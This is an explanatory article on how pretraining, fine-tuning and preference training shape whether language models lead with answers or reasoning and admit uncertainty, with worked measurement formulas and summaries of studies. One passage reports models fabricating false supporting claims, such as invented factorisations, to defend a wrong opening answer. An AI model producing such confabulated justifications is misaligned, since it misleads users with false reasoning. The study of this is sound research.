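# How training data shapes whether language models lead with conclusions or reasoning and admit uncertainty

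## From training text to a default way of answering

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one fragment at a time, based on patterns in a very large body of earlier text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. They can answer a question such as "Is 1,001 a prime number?" in several forms. An answer-first reply states the conclusion before the reasons: "No. It is 7 × 11 × 13." A reasoning-first reply gives the reasons first: "Dividing 1,001 by 7 gives exactly 143, so 1,001 has a factor besides 1 and itself, and it isn't prime." A model might also admit uncertainty: "I'm not sure. It isn't even, but it could have a larger factor." The question doesn't specify a form, and which one a model uses, and how often, depends largely on its training data.

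### The stages of training

The model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. A reply that opens with "No" therefore fixes its conclusion before any reasons are written. If the reply works through a division first, the model predicts "No" from text that includes that division.

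Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Developers feed the model the openings of books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjust it until it predicts well what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that begins with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs the procedure for multiplying long numbers. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 model family, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. The result of this stage is a base model, which continues documents and has had no special training as an assistant.

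Mid-training continues the pretraining task on different text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a stage between pretraining and all later training that aims to strengthen chosen skills such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. One recipe in another survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), raises mathematics and code to about 70% of the data. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens for mid-training and deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces", which are long passages of written-out reasoning. The model therefore trains on text that goes from question through reasoning to answer well before anyone trains it to converse. Some of the effect lasts, since *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) found that models mid-trained on text with added reasoning did better after later reinforcement learning than models mid-trained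 on raw text. That result concerns correct solutions, though, and doesn't show what the replies looked like.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts paired with the replies the developer wants. The model still learns to predict tokens, but now they are the tokens of those replies. In the examples for the "Think" version of Olmo 3, long reasoning traces come before the final answer, and a model trained on enough of these learns to start its replies with reasoning.

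Preference training uses choices between replies. Developers may train a separate reward model on human choices and use it to score new replies. They may also train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, as the Olmo team did, using a method called direct preference optimisation. Whatever the preferred replies have in common becomes more likely, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. For the "Instruct" version, Ettinger and colleagues controlled the length of the replies in the pairs to encourage short ones.

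In reinforcement learning, the model produces several replies to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. In mathematics, the score often depends only on whether the final answer is right. But if replies that work through the problem before answering are right more often, training will favour them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company once advised its models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and its current models learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

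Olmo 3 also shows that two models can diverge late in training. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Think and Instruct versions share pretraining, mid-training and a round of fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Think then goes through preference training and reinforcement learning. Instruct is first fine-tuned again, on instructions, and then goes through its own preference training and reinforcement learning. Think writes out a reasoning trace before answering, while Instruct gives short, direct replies without one. Since nearly all their training text is the same, the late stages must account for the difference. Pretraining may still matter, because the late stages may only select among forms that earlier text supplied. Separating the two effects takes controlled experiments on data mixtures.

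### What counts as a default

A default is what a model does when the prompt contains nothing about how to answer. The same prompt can produce different replies, so a default is more precisely a set of frequencies. For example, a model might give the answer first in 90% of its replies to yes/no questions.

A model's default way of answering doesn't show everything it is able to do. In *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), ChatGPT answers a problem without reasoning when the prompt doesn't ask for any, but works through it step by step when the prompt includes "Please explain the answer with the reasoning." The model could write out its reasoning before the final answer, which is called a chain of thought, but didn't do so by default. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports the opposite default for ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1, which wrote chains of thought unasked when given reasoning problems.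 The two observations need not conflict, because ChatGPT has run on many models, and defaults depend on the model and the kind of question.

When a model gives a one-word reply to "Answer yes or no", it is following an instruction, and the reply doesn't show how it would have answered without one. Users may not know that such an instruction exists. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, notes that users may be unaware of messages that OpenAI or an app's developer has placed in the conversation. A customer-service bot that never explains its answers may be running on a model that gives long answers by default but has been instructed to be brief.

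The Model Spec is also the clearest account of the defaults a developer intends. OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can set or change system rules. Below these are the developer level, the user level, and finally guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness is a user-level default, so only an explicit instruction can override it. OpenAI writes defaults down to make the model's behavior predictable. A request for code may not specify whether the user also wants an explanation, and a model that decided this afresh each time would be hard to rely on.

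Two of the guidelines apply to the replies about 1,001. OpenAI's guideline on directness ranks a good answer, possibly followed by an explanation, above reasoning followed by a good answer, and ranks a poor answer far below both. When the user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, the preferred reply opens with "about 100" and then lists the assumptions. Working through the estimate before giving the number counts as a minor fault, and giving the number with no explanation counts as a violation. On hard problems, if the model cannot reason in a hidden chain of thought (text the user doesn't see), avoiding errors takes priority over directness, and the model may show its working first.

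The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "possibly", that makes a statement less committed. OpenAI suggests that a model say "I don't know" when it has no leading guess and "I think" when it has a guess that could well be wrong.

OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match the document, for several reasons. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and models may apply what they learn to new situations in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a comparable document for the Claude models, gives a similar warning and adds that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Its example is a rule to always recommend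 professional help in emotional conversations, which could generalise into a habit of self-protection. A published guideline is therefore good evidence of what a developer is training towards, but finding out whether the model follows it requires counting how often its replies do so.

### Defaults as a mixture of sources

Why should the make-up of the data fix a default at all? The usual explanation treats training text as a mixture of many kinds of source, each with its own habits. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put it as an integral over hidden "concepts" behind documents. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes it as a sum and notes that the hidden variable can be anything from a style of writing to the parameters of a task. With s standing for a kind of source, it reads:

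p(reply | prompt) = Σₛ p(s | prompt) × p(reply | prompt, s)

The probability of a reply is a sum over kinds of source. Each term is the probability that a text beginning like this prompt comes from that kind of source, multiplied by the probability that such a source would continue with this reply. The first probability, p(s | prompt), is the source's weight. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(s), the source's share of the data, times p(prompt | s), the probability of finding this prompt in that source. A request for a particular form shifts the weights towards sources where such requests occur. If the prompt doesn't mention form, the model uses the mix it learned for that kind of question.

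An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 yes/no questions, 800 of them on quiz pages and 200 on forums. Quiz pages give the answer first 95% of the time and forums 70% of the time, so 760 + 140 = 900 of the questions have answer-first replies. A model that has learned these proportions exactly will meet a new yes/no question with

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90,

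a 90% chance of answering first. The same text also contains 1,000 arithmetic questions, 950 from worked solutions that always reason first and 50 from answer keys that never do. For arithmetic the chance of answering first is 5%. Pooled over both kinds of question, the model answers first 47.5% of the time, a figure that describes its behaviour on neither.

A question's wording also affects how the model answers, even when it contains no instruction. Suppose someone phrases a yes/no question in a chatty way that is 16 times as common on forums as on quiz pages. The odds that the text comes from a forum rather than a quiz page rise from 1:4 to 4:1. The chance of an answer-first reply falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75, so answering first is still the default.

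The best support for the formula comes from small models trained on artificial data. Xie and colleagues trained models on documents generated from hidden concepts and found that the models could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, an ability that depended on the data's concept structure. They also proved that the weight of each rival concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples when the right concept is distinct enough from its rivals.

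In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained two small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of coin tosses. The first network saw sequences whose probability of a "one" was either 0.2 or 0.8, while the second saw sequences with any probability from 0 to 1. Both were then tested on the same sequences, each with a true probability of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first network did better by 2.293 bits, compared with 2.290 bits from an exact Bayesian calculation. Networks trained on an unlabelled mixture of three families of sequence also came close to the exact mixture prediction.

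In a further test that may bear on defaults, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols so that the sequences no longer fitted the family used in training. Even after 1,024 tokens, the network still lost 2.309 bits more per prediction than a predictor that knew the true source. This is close to the theoretical 2.237 bits for a model that can interpret the data only through its old family. More evidence in the prompt doesn't help when nothing in the mix the model learned fits that evidence.

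Training a chatbot differs greatly from these experiments. The artificial sequences had at most 64 different symbols and came from sources the experimenters had defined, whereas nobody has a complete list of the kinds of source in ordinary text. Preference training and reinforcement learning are a bigger difficulty because neither is designed to match the proportions of any body of text, so after those stages the weights are no longer shares of the training data. Marks and colleagues describe a way to extend the idea, in which a base model can simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, by raising the weight of the kinds of character that would have given the rewarded replies. They are unsure how complete this account is. It is also harder to test than the coin experiment, because no one can calculate those weights in advance. The formula is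 probably a fair guide to base models, but for a finished chatbot it is better at explaining why defaults vary with the question than at predicting how strong they are.

Turning a model's probabilities into text can exaggerate a habit. Software may draw each token at random according to those probabilities, or always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. A setting called temperature (T) allows for options between these two. It raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. At T = 0.5, this means squaring each probability before rescaling. In the invented example, if the choice between two opening tokens decides the form of the reply, the share of answer-first replies is as follows.

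| Kind of question | Random draw | Temperature 0.5 | Likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 90% | 98.8% | nearly 100% |
| Arithmetic | 5% | 0.3% | nearly 0% |

The last column includes "nearly" because 90% is an average. The wording of a few yes/no questions may lower the chance of answering first to below one half, and greedy decoding then produces the other form.

Greedy decoding can make a model always use a style of reply that has less than half of the probability. Suppose reasoning-first replies have 60% of the probability, spread evenly over six opening words such as "Let's" and "First", while "Yes" has 25% and "No" has 15%. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, "Yes", so the model answers first every time, even though reasoning first was more likely overall. A figure for a model's default therefore applies only to the decoding setting used to measure it.

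## How a default is measured

To measure a default, a researcher asks a model many questions that don't mention the form of the answer, keeps the decoding settings fixed, and counts how many answers have a particular feature. The feature depends on the habit being measured.

### Order of answer and reasons

The simplest measure is the share of replies that state the answer before any reason:

answer-first rate = answer-first replies / replies with both an answer and a reason

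Suppose a model gives 200 replies, 150 of them contain both an answer and reasoning, and 120 of those open with the answer. The answer-first rate is 120/150 = 80%. The other 50 replies, such as a bare "No", should be counted separately, because including them in the denominator would lower the rate to 60%. With 150 independent replies, chance alone can move an 80% rate by about 6 points either way.

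It can be hard to say where the answer comes in a long reply. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave models personal disputes from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" and examined 9,831 of the resulting reasoning traces. They divided the number of characters before the first sign of a verdict by the length of the trace. Only 8.9% of traces took a side in the first 15% of the text, but many traces open by retelling the story. When the researchers left out the retelling, 58.2% took a side in the first third of what remained. Some of that rise comes from the looser cut-off, but a model judge that looked for early verdicts also found them in 58.3% of traces.

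### Hedging, abstaining and guessing

Doubt needs at least three rates:

hedging rate = answers containing a hedge / answers given

abstention rate = abstentions / questions

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + abstained)

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 35 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 25. Its abstention rate is 25%. If 30 of its 75 answers contain a hedge, its hedging rate is 40%. Its guessing rate is 35/60, or 58%, because it answered 35 of the 60 questions it didn't get right instead of abstaining.

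Researchers often call the guessing rate the "hallucination rate", but they also use that name for other ratios. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), it means wrong answers as a share of all questions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, uses it for the guessing rate as defined here. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, adds partly right answers to the guessing rate's denominator. The same 100 replies give very different figures under these definitions.

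| Ratio | Result | Where it is the "hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|
| wrong / all questions | 35% | *When Should LLMs Abstain?* |
| wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 58% | *MedMemoryBench* |
| wrong / (wrong + abstained + partly right) | 54%, if 5 of the 40 right answers are only partly right | Jackson and colleagues |

Two models with the same knowledge can differ widely in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave an acceptable description for 38.80% of the items. Llama was wrong on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, and both abstained on the rest. Llama therefore guessed on 49% of the items it did not describe acceptably, and Gemma on 96%.

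A low guessing rate doesn't prove good judgement. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, and the models that abstained most on those also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones. A test therefore needs questions the model can answer as well as questions it can't. Jackson and colleagues score both kinds of question with one index, 100 × (right − wrong) / questions, which gives 5 in the invented example. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would rank fourth among the 36 models they tested.

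The test doesn't strictly measure a default, because the prompt forbids explanation and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. The results also depend on the grading rules. For example, if a reply says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment and then names two candidates, the grader counts it as an abstention, even when one of them is right.

### Fit between words and knowledge

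A model that hedges often may still hedge in the wrong places. When it states its confidence as a percentage, the usual check is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model attaches 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 45 are right (75%), and 50% confidence to another 40, of which 22 are right (55%). The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. An error of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. A model that gives 67% confidence every time and is right 67% of the time also scores zero, although its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

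Models seldom give percentages unless asked. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that invited the model to express its confidence as a percentage, in words, or not at all. They analysed the replies in words using Yule's Y, which measures association in a two-by-two table. The counts below are invented.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
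| Strengthener ("certainly") | a = 45 | b = 15 |
| Weakener ("possibly") | c = 10 | d = 30 |

The standard formula, as in R Documentation's *Yule {psych}*, starts from the odds ratio, ad/bc:

Y = (√(ad/bc) − 1) / (√(ad/bc) + 1)

The odds ratio is 1,350/150 = 9, so Y = (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the choice of words is unrelated to whether the answer is right, and a negative value means the model uses confident words more often when it is wrong. Y equals 1 whenever either b or c is 0, so a model could make hundreds of confident errors and still get a perfect score if its few hedged answers were all wrong. Y also excludes replies with neither confident nor hedging words.

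Both measures need an answer key. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared the wording with the model's own consistency instead. They sampled 20 more answers to the same question and took confidence to be the share that didn't contradict the original. A model judge scored how decisive the original sounded, from 0 to 1. For a reply with one assertion:

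faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If 8 of the 20 answers contradict "He was born in 1961", the model's confidence in that claim is 0.6. A reply that states the claim flatly has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6. If the reply adds "probably" and the judge rates its decisiveness at 0.7, it scores 0.9. A model that repeats the same mistake 20 times counts as confident, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

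If a hedge is given a fixed value based on trivia questions, say 70% for "I think", that value is unreliable in another subject. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested a similar method in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For 13 models, they averaged the confidence behind each hedge on one set of questions and used the average to predict confidence elsewhere. The models' average errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set. Every model did worse on different sets, where the errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.29.

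### Style

Counting ordinary grammatical features can reveal a consistent style. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features in English texts and found groups of features whose frequencies rise and fall together. Stories, for example, have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while contracts have few of either, so these features belong to a dimension running from narrative to non-narrative. Biber identified six such dimensions, including one that runs from involved, conversational writing to dense, informational writing.

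Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts and compared each model's continuation with the real one. Their score for a dimension is

b = mean of (human score − model score) / SE

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts. This allows for the fact that people's style drifts too. If the human continuations average −1 on a dimension, the model's average −7, and SE is 0.3, then b = 6/0.3 = 20. For a single overall figure, the researchers square the six scores, add them up and take the square root. Standard errors shrink as texts are added, so the scores are comparable only between models tested on the same collection.

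The other approach is to train a classifier, a program that guesses which model wrote a text. The researcher collects replies from several models to the same prompts, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. With five models in equal numbers, random guessing is right 20% of the time. If the classifier gets 620 of 1,000 texts right, it achieves (0.62 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 52.5% of the possible improvement over chance. The test replies must answer prompts that weren't used in training, or the classifier may recognize models by their content on particular topics. Even then it may rely on reply length or bullet points, so a high score shows that the texts differ but not how. Biber's dimensions are less sensitive but easier to interpret.

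### Persistence

Persistence compares two rates, one under a silent prompt and one under an instruction to do the opposite:

gap = rate under the silent prompt − rate under the opposite instruction

Suppose a model gives its answer before its reasons in 90% of replies by default, and in 15% when the prompt asks for reasons first. The gap is 75 points, and the instruction has mostly overridden the default. If the second rate is 80%, the gap is only 10 points and the default has persisted. But a habit that falls from 12% to 2% also has a gap of 10 points, even though the instruction has nearly eliminated it. Any report of the gap should therefore include both rates.

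The experiment by Yona and colleagues comes close to this design. Under their standard prompt, the models never hedged and declined to answer about 1% of the time. When also told to hedge if uncertain, they declined about 10% of the time. However, the standard prompt limited answers to one sentence, which may itself discourage hedging.

### Errors in the counting

Word lists are the simplest way to find hedges, but probably also the most error-prone. "May" is a hedge in "this may be wrong", but it gives permission in "you may leave", and in lowercased text it can also be the month. The list that Ulmer and colleagues used treats "may" as a weakener and "will" and "fact" as strengtheners, so "in fact" adds to the count of confident language. Lists also conflict with one another. Ulmer and colleagues count "likely" as a strengthener, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva count it as a hedge.

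Word lists can also be unbalanced. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) uses 536 terms, of which 386 signal doubt and only 46 signal certainty, so a program using that list has many more ways to detect doubt than certainty.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted hedges more carefully than most researchers. Their score is the number of strengtheners minus the number of hedges, per 100 words, so a 120-word explanation with one strengthener and four hedges scores −2.5. They ignored any hedge or strengthener that had a word such as "not" among the three words before it. They also considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but dropped all three after finding no real hedge in 200 randomly chosen uses. Their program still counts every "may" as a hedge, and it only partly detects phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure,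 but".

Even a correctly identified hedge may not express doubt about anything in particular. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) separates genuine markers, which tie a claim to its evidence ("some studies suggest"), from performed hesitancy, which only sounds uncertain. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the model-written essays as in the human ones. But the prompt had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, so this isn't evidence about their defaults. Unlike a word list, a language model can take context into account. Liu and Cohan used one to extract hedges, and it found all the hedges that people had marked in 300 samples. Of what it extracted, 97% was correct.

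The prompt is another source of error. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which developers use to set up a model, 22.5% of verdicts changed. Repeating the original prompt unchanged produced about 8% disagreement. A rate measured with one version of a prompt may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model, so it is safer to try several versions and report the spread.

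Requiring a fixed answer format can hide a model's default behavior. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models to choose a verdict from a list that included "not enough information", the models withheld a verdict only 0.2% and 2.0% of the time in two versions of the prompt. When the researchers sent only the dispute, with no instructions, 21.0% of replies gave no verdict.

That last figure depends on a model judge that sorted free-form advice into the same categories. On a sample checked by hand, the judge found no verdict in 40% of replies, while the two human raters found none in 15% to 19%. The judge probably misclassified hedged advice as abstention. Scaling the 21% down in the same proportion gives 8% to 10%. This correction is rough because the sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies, but the gap between free and forced replies remains after it. The human raters agreed with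 each other on only 68% of the sample, so part of the problem is the categories themselves.

### What each study design shows about causes

A careful measurement shows what a model does. Whether it also shows why depends on what the researcher compares.

Comparing finished models is the easiest design, but it gives the weakest evidence about causes because the models differ in data, size and training methods. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked how often a model reached the same verdict under three prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so 19.5 percentage points more often than the company's GPT-4.1, which doesn't. When they compared models built on the same base, the reasoning version's advantage was only 1.4 points for Claude 3.7 (with versus without extended thinking) and 2.7 points for DeepSeek (R1 versus V3). This suggests that reasoning explains little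 of the gap between the two OpenAI models.

Comparing checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in training, can show when a habit appears. If a model states its conclusion first in 40% of replies before preference training and 85% after it, something in that stage caused the change, whether the content of the preferred replies, the training method or the extra training itself. Differences in prompts can also affect the comparison. Milička and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 both as a base model and after instruction training. The base model continued a text without being told to, but the trained version needed an instruction, which may have affected its style.

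Researchers come closest to isolating a cause when they train copies of the same model with the same method and amount of text, changing only one property of the examples. Suppose 10% of one copy's examples and 90% of the other's put the answer first, and the trained copies answer first in 22% and 81% of replies. The data then account for the 59-point difference, provided that it is much larger than the difference between copies trained on the same data with different random settings. The best way to vary the order is to rearrange the same sentences, because new examples could also differ in length, topic or difficulty. Because training many copies is expensive, these experiments often use small models or only the later stages of training, and the effect may be larger or smaller in a commercial chatbot.

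## Conclusion first or reasoning first

Because a language model writes from left to right, an answer it writes first can't use the reasons it writes afterwards. With q for the question, a for the answer and r for the reasons, the probability of a whole reply is

answer-first: p(a | q) × p(r | q, a)

reasoning-first: p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

Both products equal p(a, r | q), so a perfect predictor would reach each answer equally often in either order. Real models don't, because they do a fixed amount of computation per token. A model that opens with "No" produces that word in one pass through the network. If it first writes a hundred tokens of reasoning, it runs a hundred more passes before answering and can use the intermediate results it has written down.

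Suppose a model is asked whether 1,001 is prime, and it correctly says "No" 60% of the time when it answers before reasoning. If it tries some divisions first, it finds the factor 7 in 90% of its replies and concludes "No" in 98% of those. In the other 10%, it says "No" half the time. Its accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932, or about 93%. These numbers are invented, but early chatbots showed gaps in accuracy at least this large.

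### Snowballing errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that they expected a model to be unable to answer in a single step:

- **Primes:** whether a number is prime, for 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000. The right answer is always yes.
- **Senators:** whether a US senator ever represented a given state and had studied at a given college. The right answer is always no.
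- **Flights:** whether a traveller can get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. The right answer is always no.

ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 answered the questions using greedy decoding, with no instruction on how to answer. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.40% of ChatGPT's replies and 95.67% of GPT-4's. Many of the other replies also gave an answer within the first few words, such as "There is no record of a U.S. Senator". ChatGPT was right on 39.87% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

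Every question in a set has the same right answer, so a model that favours one word will get nearly the whole set right or nearly all of it wrong. Scores this far below chance therefore reflect which word each model favoured as well as how hard the questions were, and GPT-4's lower score doesn't show that it was worse at factoring than ChatGPT.

More importantly, the models usually rejected the false claims in their explanations when asked about them separately. When asked whether 9791 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the factors 13 × 751. In a new conversation, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is divisible by 13, and then by 751, and it answered no both times. They repeated this check for the false claims behind every wrong answer. On average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

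| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | False claims rejected when shown alone | Wrong answers with "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 30.6% | 64.1% | 0% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |

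(For ChatGPT on senators, the paper prints 68.6%, but its own counts, 98 of 153, give 64.1%. The correction lowers ChatGPT's average to about 66%.)

Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. After a model writes "No", the most likely continuation is text that fits that answer, and a made-up factorisation fits better than an admission of error. The check has a weakness, since the researchers report no matching set of true claims. On the prime questions, a model that tended to say "No" would call the number composite and then deny that 13 divides it. This tendency can't fully explain the results, because on the flight and senator questions the wrong answer was "Yes" and the later rejection was "No".

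They also cite a theorem that a transformer can't solve certain problems in one step once the problems are large enough. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, one such problem is finding out whether a chain of flights connects two cities. But the theorem doesn't show whether 12 flights is large enough, and it doesn't apply to the senator questions, which depend mainly on memory.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. So both models could do most of these tasks, but usually got them wrong when they answered in their default way. Reasoning first didn't remove snowballing, however, because an early mistake in the reasoning can commit a model to further errors, much as an early "No" can. GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes, and in 55 of them it rejected its own false step when asked about it separately.

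Greedy decoding, which can exaggerate a habit, doesn't seem to explain these results. When the researchers sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 instead, the average error rates changed by less than two percentage points.

### Where the habit came from

Zhang and colleagues point out that people who answer a yes/no question in English, and in many other languages, often say "yes" or "no" before they explain. They suggest that both models answered first because models trained on such text, especially those trained to follow instructions, reproduce that order. This remains a hypothesis because OpenAI hasn't released either model's training data, and the researchers could neither inspect it nor retrain the models on different data.

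*When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from about the same time, found ChatGPT doing the opposite. The researchers gave it six sets of arithmetic problems and six sets of other reasoning tasks. Given only the question, ChatGPT wrote out its steps before the answer for most of the arithmetic problems, but on other tasks it usually gave the answer straight away. The researchers don't report how often each happened, but the accuracy figures give an indirect indication. They compared three prompts: one that asked for the answer at once, one with the question alone, and one that added "Let's think step by step".

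| Task | Answer at once | Question alone | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.0% | 75.8% | 74.4% |
| Working out dates | 46.1% | 68.0% | 70.7% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 30.7% | 27.7% | 58.9% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 1.0% | 2.6% | 70.4% |

On school mathematics, ChatGPT did as well when given only the question as when explicitly told to reason first, as one would expect if it was already doing so. On problems about swapped objects and last letters, it did about as badly with the question alone as when told to answer immediately. The date problems showed the same pattern as the mathematics, so the split is probably not exactly between arithmetic and other tasks.

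Chen and colleagues think it plausible that ChatGPT answered arithmetic problems step by step because OpenAI had fine-tuned it on similar problems with step-by-step solutions. GPT-3, an earlier model without that training, scored 10.4% on GSM8K when asked for the answer at once and 40.7% when told to think step by step. One of the printed replies also supports their view, because in it ChatGPT puts each calculation inside double angle brackets, as GSM8K's own worked solutions do. ChatGPT had very likely trained on text in that format, though the brackets don't show at which stage.

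The two papers are compatible if the default order depends on the kind of question, as the mixture account of training data predicts. Yes/no questions would lead the model to follow text in which people answer and then explain, and word problems would lead it to follow worked solutions. The prime questions are arithmetic in yes/no form, and ChatGPT answered them before explaining, which suggests that the form of the question mattered more than its subject. Neither paper tested this directly by asking about the same numbers in both forms, such as "Is 9791 prime?" and "What are the prime factors of 9791?" A stronger test would be to fine-tune two copies of one model on the same examples, with the answer first for one copy and the reasoning first for the other.

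### The same questions in both orders

A prompt can ask for either order, which makes it possible to see how much the order changes the answers. Zikai Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, started from a well-known error, the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude got the comparison right when asked in the ordinary way but wrong when told to answer first. Xie turned this into a benchmark. Each multiple-choice question goes to the model twice, once with a request to give the option in the first sentence and then the logic, and once with the order reversed. The score is

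consistency = questions with the same answer in both orders / all questions

Across four models and four sets of questions, consistency ranged from 65.8% (Gemini 1.5 Flash on logic puzzles) to 90.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a humour task). If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, so Gemini made at least one error on 34.2% of the puzzles. Some of that disagreement might have occurred even if the order had stayed the same, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Xie doesn't correct for this, so the scores overstate the effect of order by an unknown amount.

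The order of reasoning and answer affected accuracy less than consistency, and not always in the same direction. On MMLU, a broad exam with questions in 57 subjects, reasoning first helped Llama 3.1 (82.1% against 76.4%) and Gemini (76.9% against 71.4%). On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, three of the four models did better when they answered first, including Llama (69.0% against 65.6%). One question is when you should watch out for vampires. Claude said that vampires aren't real when it answered first, but when it reasoned first, it went through vampire folklore step by step and concluded that you should watch out for them at night. Reasoning first therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer when the right answer is simple and the reasoning can wander.

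Order also matters for questions with no right answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three models whether they supported affordable housing and how they would vote. When the models gave a brief explanation before choosing, their choices matched their direct choices 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7% of the time. Agreement was higher for all three when the explanation came after the choice. The opinions in a simulated survey will therefore depend partly on where the prompt puts the explanation.

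A newer model may also contradict its opening instead of defending it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a model has to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash. When its prompt told it to lead with specifics, it wrote "Short answer: Walk" but ended by advising the user to drive there. The paper calls the text after "Walk" a rationalisation, but that text corrects the opening. A user who reads only the first line still gets the wrong advice.

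### Models that don't write left to right

Diffusion language models let researchers test whether left-to-right writing itself causes the problem. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, blanks out the rest and repeats. Words near the end of a reply can therefore be chosen before words near the beginning.

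Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, compared such models with Qwen2.5-7B, which writes left to right. They made 1,000 problems in which the model has to find numbers hidden in a long passage and put them into a formula, such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen got 91.8% right when it gave its reasoning first, but only 29.4% when it gave the answer first. LLaDA, a diffusion model, fell only from 69.0% to 57.3%.

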